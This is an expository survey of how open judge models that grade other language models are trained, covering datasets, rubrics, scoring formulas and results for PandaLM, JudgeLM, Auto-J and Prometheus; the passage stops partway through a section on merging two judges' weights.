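# Training data and rubrics for open evaluator models that judge AI outputs

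## What a training example for a judge model contains

A judge model, or evaluator model, is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to separate good training data from bad, and to supply the reward when they train a new model by trial and error. Earlier automatic grading mostly counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended questions, as Li, Jiang and colleagues explain in *From Generation to Judgment* (2024). A judge instead reads the answer and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a choice between answers, or a yes or no on one requirement.

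### Why people train open judges

The easiest judge to use is a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which runs on its owner's servers and is available to outsiders through a paid interface (an API). In *PROMETHEUS*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) put the cost of grading four model variants with GPT-4 on 1,000 test items at over $2,000. Prices have since dropped. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) list $0.15 per million input tokens (word fragments) for GPT-4o-mini and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. At those rates, a million verdicts on 1,000-token inputs would cost $150 and $5,000 respectively, before any charge for output.

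The number of verdicts can be large. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model against lists of criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and each prompt had 7 to 20 criteria, so checking each criterion separately takes 112 to 320 verdicts per prompt on each pass.

Some data cannot be shared outside the organization that holds it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 104 of 130 studies used closed judges, in a field where the law often prevents sending patient records to outside APIs. *ExpertLongBench* (2025), a benchmark of long professional writing tasks, raises the same concern about law and education.

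Closed models also change without notice. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) leaves them out of its tests mainly because nobody can reproduce a score after the provider updates or withdraws the model. Outsiders also can't check whether a closed judge saw the test items in training.

Open judges can match closed ones in some cases. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of computer-use agents, a trained open judge with nine billion parameters performs as well as the average closed judge. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small open models that had no special training as judges. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best at checking solutions against a known answer, with 89.55% accuracy, but ranked ninth at scoring conversations from 1 to 5. Training data can probably help most with open-ended grading.

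### One example, part by part

Suppose a user pastes in a notice and asks for a summary of at most 40 words. The notice reads: "The water company will replace a valve on Elm Street on Tuesday. Homes there will have no water from 9 am to 1 pm. Residents should store drinking water beforehand. When the supply returns, they should run the cold tap for two minutes before drinking." A full training example for this invented case could look like this:

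| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Summarization |
| Prompt | The notice, with the request for a summary of at most 40 words |
| Answer to judge | Elm Street will have no water on Tuesday from 9 am to 3 pm while the company replaces a valve. Store drinking water beforehand. |
| Criterion | Does the summary agree with the source? |
| Score 1 | Most statements contradict the source or have no basis in it. |
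| Score 2 | Several details that readers would act on are wrong. |
| Score 3 | One detail that readers would act on is wrong. |
| Score 4 | Only a minor detail is inexact. |
| Score 5 | Every statement agrees with the source. |
| Reference answer | Elm Street will have no water on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm. Store drinking water beforehand. When supply returns, run the cold tap for two minutes before drinking. |
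| Critique | The street, day and reason are right, but the summary ends the shut-off at 3 pm and the notice ends it at 1 pm. Residents would plan around the wrong hour. |
| Score | 3 |
| Correction | Elm Street will have no water on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm while the company replaces a valve. Store drinking water beforehand. |

Few datasets have every row of the table. In Kim and colleagues' Feedback Collection, the judge receives the prompt, the answer, the criterion with its five score descriptions, and the reference answer. It then writes a critique before giving a score, so it has to state its reasons first, and a reader can check them. Because the judge has the reference answer, it doesn't have to solve the task itself. Other datasets include scenario labels and corrections.

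The score descriptions define what each score means. Without them, judges tend to cluster their scores. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that direct scoring can produce many scores of the same value.

The answer's second fault is that it leaves out the advice about the tap. Neither the critique nor the correction addresses this omission, because the criterion covers only agreement with the source. A judge trained on this example learns to grade one quality at a time, and it isn't trained to detect omissions if the dataset lacks a criterion for completeness.

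### The same case as a comparison and as a checklist

The example above is pointwise, meaning that the judge grades one answer on its own. A pairwise example contains two answers and records which is better. If the summary above is answer A, answer B might be "Elm Street's water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to 1 pm. Store drinking water beforehand." The pairwise example would contain the prompt, both answers, the verdict "B" and perhaps a critique comparing the answers.

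A checklist replaces the five-step scale with weighted yes/no criteria. The weights here come from Gunjal and colleagues, who labelled criteria as essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9).

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the hours as 9 am to 1 pm | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Tells residents to run the cold tap before drinking | 0.7 | no | no |
| Stays within 40 words | 0.7 | yes | yes |
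| Mentions the valve | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Avoids advice that the notice does not contain | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Write w for the weight of a criterion and b for the verdict on it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score of an answer is the weight it earned divided by the weight on offer:

r = sum(w·b) / sum(w)

The weights add up to 3.6. Answer A earns 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.9, so its score is 1.9 / 3.6 = 0.53. Answer B earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.6 and scores 0.72. With equal weights, both would meet three of the five criteria and tie at 0.60, because mentioning the valve would count as much as giving the correct hour. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

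Weights reduce this problem but don't remove it. Answer A still gets more than half the points even though it misinforms every household on the street. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as compensation, in which easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer missed. One remedy is to group criteria so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. Another is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for a single overall score. This worked better than the weighted sum in most of the tests by Gunjal and colleagues, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

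Datasets also differ in how they score faults. The last criterion in the checklist gives points for avoiding a fault. Rao and Callison-Burch instead allow negative weights, so a fault subtracts points and the denominator is the sum of the positive weights only. Under that rule, the same answers score 1.0 / 2.7 = 0.37 for A and 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 for B. Anyone who pools scores from several datasets has to convert them to one rule first.

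The checklist scores determine the pairwise verdict, "B", because 0.72 is higher than 0.53. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the checklist can't be recovered from the verdict. A reader who sees only "B" can't tell that A got the hours wrong or that both summaries forgot the tap.

### How widely a criterion applies

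A rubric is the set of criteria for judging an answer, together with any weights or score descriptions. A global criterion, such as "The answer is concise," fits almost any prompt. A scenario criterion, such as "The summary agrees with the source," can be shared by every summarization prompt in a dataset. A prompt-specific criterion, such as "Gives the hours as 9 am to 1 pm," fits only one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats these as one kind of object at different levels of detail, with general expectations about quality narrowed first to a domain and then to a prompt.

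One careful author can write shared criteria that cover thousands of prompts, but the judge must then work out what "agrees with the source" requires in each case. Prompt-specific criteria spell this out in advance, but a person or model has to write them for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked less well for training than prompt-specific rubrics, which they attributed to the generic list missing requirements and common errors. Their generic criteria were also weighted equally, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording.

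The checklist above contains ten criterion labels, each a recorded verdict on whether one answer meets one criterion. Without the columns for A and B, it would be a rubric-only example, which has criteria but no verdicts. The two datasets that Gunjal and colleagues released, one in medicine and one in science with about 20,000 prompts each, are of this sort, and so is *RubricHub* (2026), with about 110,000 prompts. Developers can use such data to teach a model to write rubrics, or to give a working judge criteria to apply. To train the judge itself, they must first collect answers and record verdicts on them.

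### How a judge learns from the data

Supervised fine-tuning is the most common method. Developers collect critiques and verdicts from a stronger teacher model and train a smaller model until it tends to produce the same text from the same input. Kim and colleagues trained their model to predict only the critique and the score, because training it to predict the prompt as well gave poor results. The method doesn't separately check the teacher's output, so the smaller model also learns the teacher's mistakes.

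Reinforcement learning needs only examples with a known correct verdict, not written critiques. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict several times for the same input, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. In *J1* (2025), by Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, an attempt earns 1 if it picks the better answer and 0 if it does not. The correct verdict can come from the way the pair was made, for instance by pairing a solution to a mathematics problem that reaches the right result with one that does not. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) criticizes this kind of reward for ignoring any written explanation in the data and giving the same credit to every step of the reasoning, including a badly chosen criterion that happened to lead to the right verdict.

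### Measuring a judge

When a judge gives scores, researchers usually report how well they correlate with scores from people or a stronger model. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's compares only how they rank the answers. Both run from −1 to 1. A judge that marks every answer one point lower than people do has a perfect correlation with them but never gives the same score, so correlation alone cannot show that a judge uses the scale correctly.

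For choices and yes/no verdicts, the simplest measure is agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human label match. Some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the human label match, and p_e is the share that would match by luck alone, given how often each side uses each label. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Ties probably explain part of that gap, because the agreement figure omits pairs that people called equal. The "agreement" figures in two papers may therefore measure different things.

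Pairwise judges also have position bias, meaning that their verdict depends on which answer comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges pairs of summaries in both orders and required them to choose one. The verdict flipped on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges matched the reference label on 60–69% of pairs with a stable verdict, but on only 47–51% of pairs whose verdict flipped, which is about chance.

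Swapping the order of the two responses exposes a judge's position bias, and training data can include both orders. Repeating the same question can miss the bias, because a judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but still leaned heavily towards one position. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded their eight-billion-parameter judge only if its verdict was correct in both orders, the rate at which swapping changed its verdict fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on a test with objectively correct answers. A pointwise judge trained on the same pairs scored each response separately, so order could not affect it, but it gave equal scores to both responses in 9.4% of the pairs.

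### What "open" covers

A developer can release any combination of a judge's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data, rubrics and code. With the weights, people can run the judge on their own machines and keep using the same version. With the training data, they can look for errors and for overlap with test sets. They can use the rubrics with a different judge, and the code lets them rebuild the data and repeat the training. The licence determines who may do any of this and whether they may do it commercially.

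According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the training code and data. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the parameters, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but it does not require the release of all the data.

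Judge models are usually built on somebody else's model. Kim and colleagues released their code, dataset and judge and called the judge fully open-source, but they built it on Llama 2, from a family of models that Meta distributes under a restrictive licence and without training code. For judges like this one, "open training data" means the examples of judging, not the text used to train the underlying model, which remains undisclosed.

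## 2023: verdicts from stronger models and criteria for each type of task

Several teams built open judges in 2023 by fine-tuning smaller models on verdicts from a closed teacher model. The PandaLM and JudgeLM teams used at least 100,000 examples but gave their judges little or no guidance on what makes an answer good. The Auto-J team wrote criteria for 58 types of task, then trained its judge on about 4,400 examples.

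### PandaLM

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, built a judge to help developers choose training settings for other models. They took prompts from Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 machine-written instructions, and gathered answers from five open models with about seven billion parameters each. GPT-3.5 compared the answers in pairs and gave each pair a verdict (1, 2 or tie), a short reason and a reference answer. In one example, the prompt asks for an instance of qualitative data, and the two answers are "customer feedback" and "a customer review". The verdict is a tie because both are correct and similar, and the reference answer is an interview transcript.

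The team discarded malformed outputs and every pair on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000 examples. The swap test removes verdicts that changed because of position bias, but it keeps any verdict that is wrong in both orders.

The team's instructions to GPT-3.5 stressed correctness, conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to the prompt. None of these words appear in the training prompt, which only tells the judge to evaluate two answers and write a reference. The judge therefore has to learn GPT-3.5's criteria from its verdicts, and it gets no practice applying criteria supplied by a user.

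For testing, three trained annotators labelled 2,500 pairs of answers to human-written prompts. The team kept the roughly 1,000 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed, so the test is probably easier than ordinary use. The seven-billion-parameter judge matched the human label on 59.3% of pairs, compared with 63.0% for its teacher, GPT-3.5, and 66.5% for GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter version reached 66.9%.

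Even the small judge was useful for its original purpose. It compared 80 training configurations for each of the five models. On 170 prompts, people preferred answers from its chosen configuration an average of 79.8 times, and those from Alpaca's default settings 25.2 times. A judge that gets four pairs in ten wrong can still pick the better model because many of its errors cancel out over many comparisons.

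### JudgeLM

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, used a stronger teacher and more varied prompts. They sampled 105,000 prompts from four public collections, including ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They collected answers from 11 open models, added the reference answers that came with the prompts, and drew pairs of answers at random. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10 and explained the scores. They used 100,000 examples for training and 5,000 for validation, and checked the validation labels by hand. The training labels cost about $4,000, or four cents per example.

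JudgeLM's prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as qualities to judge. The list is the same for poems, programs and summaries, and the prompt doesn't define what a score of 4 or 7 means. All four qualities are combined into a single score. Asking for detail every time may also reward long answers when the user wanted a short one.

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so a user can stop it after the scores. Kim and colleagues chose the reverse order. On eight graphics processors, the smallest JudgeLM took 3 minutes to score 5,000 pairs of answers, or 50 minutes with explanations. In a test with a small training set, putting the explanation first barely changed agreement with GPT-4 (75.5% instead of 75.9%) but reduced the judge's preference for whichever answer it was shown first.

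### Swapped answers and optional references

Zhu and colleagues changed the training data in three ways to make the judge more reliable. They tested each change on a seven-billion-parameter judge trained on 3,500 examples, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard.

Swap augmentation adds a copy of a training example in which the two answers trade places, along with their scores and the labels "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" in the explanation. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places rose from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by less than a point.

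Reference support addresses gaps in the judge's knowledge. The team added a reference answer to each example and had GPT-4 judge the pair of answers again with the reference in view. In one example, the task is to identify which of seven companies mainly sell cloud software and which make semiconductors. The judge gave an answer that called Intel and AMD cloud-software companies 8 out of 10 without a reference and 3 with one.

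A judge trained only on examples with references, or only on examples without them, does worse on the other format. The team therefore used reference drop, which randomly replaces some examples that have references with versions that don't. The table shows agreement with GPT-4 in each case.

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| All without references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
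| All with references | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Random mixture (reference drop) | 76.9% | 80.4% |

In the first row, a judge trained without reference answers gave worse verdicts when it was shown a good one. Developers who want a judge to use optional information, such as a reference answer, probably need training examples both with and without it.

The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, agreed with GPT-4 on 90.1% of validation pairs. Zhu and colleagues compare this with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but JudgeLM was trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, which is a different task from agreeing with another person. On PandaLM's human-labelled test, the same judge scored 75.2%. Model size mattered a great deal. The 33-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4 more often after training on 3,500 examples (85.4%) than the seven-billion-parameter judge did after 100,000 (83.7%).

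The team also compared the two datasets on the same base model. Trained on 3,500 JudgeLM examples, the model agreed with GPT-4 on 71.3% of pairs, compared with 68.6% when trained on PandaLM's 300,000. The test favours JudgeLM because GPT-4 labelled both the test and JudgeLM's training data. Training on the PandaLM data made verdicts more consistent when the answers swapped places (74.8% against 69.6%).

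The JudgeLM team allows only academic use of its dataset, citing OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to develop competitors.

### Auto-J's scenarios and criteria

A judge that applies one standard of quality to every task can go wrong when tasks call for different things. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, tested several judges on two drafts of an email telling a family about Thanksgiving flights. People preferred the second draft, which was more casual and asked what to bring. According to an earlier preprint of the paper (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023), PandaLM chose the first draft on the grounds that it was more concise and followed the instruction more closely. Auto-J, the judge the team trained, chose the second and cited its tone and personal touch.

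To build Auto-J's data, the team defined 58 scenarios in eight groups: summarization, exam questions, code, creative writing, functional writing (such as job applications and legal documents), rewriting, general communication, and a group of language-processing tasks such as translation and keyword extraction. One scenario, "others", takes whatever fits nowhere else. The team then wrote 332 criteria by hand. Some belong to one scenario, and several scenarios share the "basic" ones. The planning scenario, for requests to plan an event or activity, has 12:

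| Type | Criterion | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Clarity | Set out objectives, tasks and a timeline |
| Content | Feasibility | Propose steps that fit the resources and constraints |
| Content | Creativity | Include original or engaging ideas |
| Content | Thoroughness | Cover essentials such as logistics and budget |
| Format | Structure | Follow a logical order with clear sections |
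| Format | Layout | Use headings, lists or tables where they help |
| Basic | Completeness | Follow every instruction and explicit limit |
| Basic | Accuracy | Contain only correct statements |
| Basic | Information richness | Give detail, examples and explanations |
| Basic | Harmlessness | Avoid offensive or discriminatory content |
| Basic | Text quality | Be fluent, consistent and free of errors |
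| Basic | Inferring intent | Make reasonable guesses or ask when the request is unclear |

Some of the criteria include exceptions. Accuracy doesn't count if the user asked for an opinion, and information richness doesn't count if the user wanted a short answer. JudgeLM's fixed line has no such exceptions. But the planning criteria have neither weights nor score descriptions, so they don't specify how many points a clear but impossible plan should lose.

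### From human preferences to GPT-4 judgments

The team took the prompts for its training data from public datasets in which people had already compared two answers to the same prompt. It kept only English text and the first exchange of each conversation. To attach the right criteria, it needed to know which scenario each prompt belonged to.

It trained a classifier for this. The team first used ChatGPT to help write about ten sample prompts per scenario and trained a rough classifier on them. The classifier then sorted real user prompts, and people checked and corrected up to 50 per scenario. Finally, the team retrained the classifier on the corrected prompts and the original samples. It then chose the right scenario for 72.6% of test prompts. If the error rate was similar on the full collection, about a quarter of the prompts got criteria for the wrong task, although the shared criteria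 would often still have fitted.

For each pair, the team gave GPT-4 the scenario's criteria and told it to mention only those that distinguished the two answers. GPT-4 also had to look for other factors specific to the prompt, then choose an answer or call a tie. The team dropped examples where GPT-4's verdict differed from the human label. They stopped at 100 examples per scenario, or earlier if the prompts ran out.

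This produced 3,436 pairwise examples. An example was kept only if GPT-4's verdict matched the human label, a check that PandaLM's data lacks. The check covers only the verdict, so an example could stay in even if GPT-4 reached the right answer for bad reasons. It also removes the pairs on which GPT-4 and people disagree, which are the ones where a student model could learn to do better than GPT-4.

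Even with the cap, the examples were spread unevenly across scenarios. According to the breakdown by Li and colleagues, 22 scenarios reached 100 examples, but 18 had fewer than 20. The note summarization scenario had two, and code simplification had one. About four-fifths of the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models. Ties make up 7% of the training pairs but 27% of the test pairs described below, so the judge was trained on few examples of answers of equal quality.

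### Two critiques merged into one

Auto-J also grades single answers, with a critique and a rating from 1 to 10. The Auto-J team selected 960 answers from Chatbot Arena, spread more evenly over the scenarios, and asked GPT-4 to describe their shortcomings. SelFee and Shepherd, two other 2023 projects, also collected critiques of single answers.

The scenario criteria had worked for pairs, but they made these critiques too narrow, because GPT-4 worked through the list and missed faults that weren't on it. The team therefore asked GPT-4 for one critique with the criteria and one without, then had it merge the two and assign a rating.

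One prompt asks for a five-day trip to France. The answer covers four days, and the fourth combines the journey from Paris to the Riviera with a full programme of sights. The critique without criteria is short and mentions both the missing day and the long journey. The critique with criteria mentions the missing day but not the journey. The rest of it follows the planning criteria and suggests a clearer timeline, more creative ideas and a budget. The merged critique includes all these points and gives the answer 5 out of 10.

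Merging recovered the specific fault, but it also kept the generic complaints that the plan lacked a budget and unusual sights, which the user had not asked for. A judge trained on such critiques may learn to criticize any plan that lacks these.

The ratings also skew low. Only 34 of the 960 training answers received a 7 or higher, possibly because the instructions asked GPT-4 to write about faults only. When the team later used Auto-J to rate 53 open models on a public leaderboard, their average ratings all fell between 4.3 and 5.7. Its ranking of the models still closely matched GPT-4's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97, but on individual answers the correlation with GPT-4's ratings was only 0.55.

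### Criteria removed from the judge's input

In early experiments, the team included the scenario criteria in Auto-J's input, as it had for GPT-4. The resulting judges performed poorly and often just paraphrased the criteria instead of applying them. The team then left the criteria out of the input and kept GPT-4's judgments as the target output, so the judge had to learn which qualities matter for an email or a plan from critiques that mention them.

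Li and colleagues give no figures for either finding, and both came from preliminary experiments with models that are now old. The paraphrasing may reflect the weakness of a 13-billion-parameter model in 2023, or the small amount of data, more than a general rule. That same year, Kim and colleagues kept the criterion in the input and trained a judge to use it.

Auto-J is easy to run because it needs no rubric or scenario label, but its input doesn't include a user's own criteria. To change the criteria it applies, users would have to create new judgments and retrain it.

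The team trained two more versions without some scenarios to test how far the learned criteria carry over. Leaving out one scenario from each group lowered agreement with people on those eight scenarios from 56.8% to 55.7%, or about two pairs. Leaving out all 11 language-processing scenarios lowered agreement on those tasks from 57.6% to 54.9%, or about seven pairs. The judge therefore did nearly as well on tasks left out of its training. The team reported no comparison that shows how much the hand-written criteria helped, which would require a version trained on GPT-4 judgments made without them.

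### Auto-J's test results

The main test has 1,392 human-labeled pairs of responses, 24 from each scenario. A judge gets credit for a pair only if its verdict matches the human label in both orders of the responses. Always answering "tie" would score 26.8%. The comparison uses the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are of historical interest.

| Scenario group | Pairs | Auto-J | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
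| Summarization | 72 | 45.8% | 59.7% |
| Exam questions | 72 | 38.9% | 51.4% |
| Code | 120 | 59.2% | 69.2% |
| Rewriting | 120 | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Creative writing | 216 | 54.6% | 66.7% |
| Functional writing | 240 | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| General communication | 288 | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Language-processing tasks and others | 264 | 57.6% | 65.2% |
| All | 1,392 | 54.8% | 61.9% |

The preprint by Li and colleagues has slightly different totals, 55.0% for Auto-J and 62.3% for GPT-4. Scores for individual task groups differ more, so small gaps between groups mean little. In the preprint, Auto-J scores 47.5% on code and beats GPT-4 on general communication by 55.2% to 52.4%.

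The gain from training is much larger than these differences. Llama 2 Chat 13B, the model Auto-J was trained from, scored 29.0%, and PandaLM scored 38.9%. Auto-J came closest to GPT-4 on general communication and functional writing. It did worst on exam questions, which it judged without reference answers.

Written explanations did not improve the judge's verdicts. A version trained to output only the verdict scored 55.0%, practically the same as the full judge. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that PandaLM's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 47.3% without reasons and reference answers in the training data. They removed both at once, so the missing reference answers may account for some of the loss.

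Auto-J's explanations can also be wrong. In one published case, it criticizes a salmon recipe for lacking cooking times, then quotes the recipe's cooking times. Even so, when four graduate students compared critiques of 232 answers, they preferred Auto-J's in 46.1% of cases and GPT-4's in 36.2%. GPT-4 wrote its critiques for this test in a single step, whereas Auto-J was trained on merged critiques.

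In October 2023 the team released the judge along with its training and test data, scenario definitions, criteria and classifier, according to the code repository for *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (2023). Other developers could therefore reuse the criteria without the judge. A Chinese translation of the data followed in December. Later projects such as EasyJudge and Praetor also organized their data by scenario.

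## 2023 to 2024: custom rubrics with a description of every score

In 2023, Kim and colleagues built a dataset for people who want to supply their own criteria, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to their boss. They called the dataset the Feedback Collection and the judge they trained on it Prometheus. A second version in 2024 added comparisons between two answers. Both judges scored very well on tests the team built in the same way as the training data, but much worse on other tests.

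### Building the Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each with one criterion and five score descriptions. They then showed GPT-4 four rubrics at a time, asked for a new one that people in some industry or setting might find practical, and had GPT-4 paraphrase the results so that the judge would be trained on similar criteria in different words. Ten rounds brought the total to 1,000. They report that the rubrics have few words in common, but paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so the number of distinct qualities may be well below 1,000.

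GPT-4 next wrote 20 prompts for each rubric, 20,000 in all, and a reference answer for each prompt. Each prompt had to set a task for which the rubric's criterion mattered, without mentioning the criterion. GPT-4 then wrote five more answers to each prompt, one for each score, and a critique of each answer, for a total of 100,000 answers with critiques. GPT-4 wrote everything except the first 50 rubrics. The team split the writing into steps because GPT-4 produced similar answers for all five scores when it wrote everything at once.

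The rubric below comes from Feedback Bench, the test set that accompanies the collection. Its criterion is "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?"

| Score | Description, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | So full of jargon that a non-expert can't follow it |
| 2 | Explains some things but "still relies heavily on jargon" |
| 3 | "Somewhat clear", but a non-expert could still struggle |
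| 4 | Mostly clear, with only a few complex terms |
| 5 | Completely clear, with no reliance on jargon |

The prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a middle school student could understand. The reference answer compares plants to little chefs and their roots to straws. The answer to be judged has a score of 3. It uses "chlorophyll", "chloroplasts" and chemical formulas with little explanation, and GPT-4's critique objects to these terms. The critique also praises the answer for using analogies, although the answer doesn't contain any.

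### Guarding against shortcuts

Each score has exactly 20,000 answers, so a judge gains nothing by favouring one score. The answers are also about the same length at every score, near 200 tokens. GPT-4 had to give each one the same number of sentences as the reference answer, which stops the judge from learning that longer answers are better. This rule is awkward for criteria about length, because an answer meant to score 1 for conciseness must have as many sentences as the reference answer, which scores 5.

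Each prompt in the dataset has only one rubric, so no answer scores 5 on one criterion and 2 on another. A judge could therefore get many training examples right by estimating overall quality and ignoring the criterion.

### Scores that record an intention

The main weakness of the Feedback Collection is that no separate grading step checked its scores. The team told GPT-4 to write a response "that would get a score of" 2, for example, and then used that number as the label. If GPT-4 instead wrote an answer worth 4, the dataset still labels it a 2 and includes a critique justifying that score.

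Some evidence suggests that this matters. When GPT-4 graded the answers in Feedback Bench in the ordinary way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74. Inconsistency in GPT-4's grading explains only part of this gap, since repeated gradings by the same version of GPT-4 correlated at 0.93 and 0.95 on Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench, two sets of answers from real chatbots.

Prometheus, with 13 billion parameters, reached 0.86 on Feedback Bench, matching the intended scores better than GPT-4 did. Kim and colleagues don't present this as proof that Prometheus is a better judge. They point out that it had trained on the same kind of data, and that GPT-4 was doing two different jobs, writing responses to fit a given score and grading responses.

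The faults in the answers may also be unusual, because GPT-4 produced them deliberately, with a top-scoring answer in its prompt. A judge that learns to spot these faults won't necessarily spot the unintended mistakes of a weaker model.

### Agreement with people

In the best-known result for Prometheus, its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores on 45 items, each with its own rubric. GPT-4 reached 0.882 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.392. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus is roughly 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 correlates better with human scores, but both are far ahead of GPT-3.5.

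The test also left out mathematics and code, and one of the paper's own examples suggests that this helped Prometheus. The task was to write a program that counts how often a given word appears in a file, but the answer had a bug that made it count every word. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the answer a 3, while Prometheus called the program correct and efficient and gave it a 5.

People also compared the critiques. They chose Prometheus's over GPT-4's 58.6% of the time, mostly because GPT-4's were too general. When they rejected a Prometheus critique, they usually did so because it was too harsh. A preferred critique isn't always correct. In one case, a chatbot was asked which way a man is facing if he looks at a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. The answer is south, but the chatbot answered east. GPT-4's critique gave the right direction, but the annotators marked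 it as too abstract. Prometheus's critique was more detailed but gave the direction as west.

### Removing parts of the training data

To find out which parts of a training example matter, Kim and colleagues retrained the seven-billion-parameter version, leaving out one part each time. The Feedback Bench columns show the correlation with the intended scores, first for rubrics in the training data and then for new ones. The last column shows the correlation with GPT-4's grades on Vicuna Bench, which has 80 chatbot prompts with hand-written rubrics.

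| Training data | Feedback Bench, familiar rubrics | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No critique | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

When the rubric was familiar, the judge performed almost as well without seeing it. This is consistent with the concern that most scores can be predicted from a response's overall quality. Seeing the rubric mattered more when it was new, and on Vicuna Bench it mattered about as much as seeing the reference answer.

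The reference answer made the largest difference on Feedback Bench. With a reference, the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself, but the way the data was made probably adds to the effect. GPT-4 was given the same reference when it wrote the weaker answers, so how much an answer differs from the reference is a good clue to its intended score.

The "no rubric" condition removes both the criterion and all five score descriptions, so the experiment can't show what the descriptions add to the criterion alone. This gap matters because the descriptions are the most distinctive part of the format and take the most work to write.

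The team also tested whether a judge needs so many rubrics. It trained another 13-billion-parameter judge on about 30,000 examples from FLASK, a dataset that has only 12 criteria, such as factuality and conciseness, but uses answers from 15 real models. Prometheus agreed with GPT-4 more closely than this judge did on Vicuna Bench (0.466 against 0.307) and slightly more closely on MT-Bench (0.473 against 0.417). The FLASK-trained judge agreed more closely on held-out FLASK prompts (0.517 against 0.467). The team concludes that a wide range of rubrics is important. This is plausible, but the two training sets also differ in size, prompts and the source of their answers.

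### From scores to pairs

A judge that scores single answers can also compare two, but it often gives both the same score. In one comparison test, the Prometheus team had to keep rerunning the model until the scores differed. *PROMETHEUS 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a pairwise dataset, the Preference Collection, built from the same prompts and answers. Each of the 20,000 prompts has five answers, which form ten pairs, so the dataset has 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score counts as the better one.

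This carries the weakness of the labels into the new dataset. In four of the ten pairs, the intended scores are only one point apart, so a small error by GPT-4 could put the wrong answer first. The dataset also has no ties, so the judge never learns to call two answers equal.

GPT-4 was given the winning answer in each pair and wrote a new critique explaining why it won, comparing both answers with the reference. Five annotators checked a sample of 200 and found that 99.5% of the critiques matched the verdict and 98.5% matched the criterion. In 88% of cases, they preferred the new critique to the two old ones joined together. These checks did not test whether the right answer had won.

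The pairwise examples include the criterion but not the score descriptions, which have no obvious use when the verdict is "A" or "B".

### Merging two judges

Training one model on both datasets seems the natural next step. Kim and colleagues instead fine-tuned two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, every weight in the new judge is an average of the two corresponding weights:

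θ = α·θ_d + (1 − α)·θ_p

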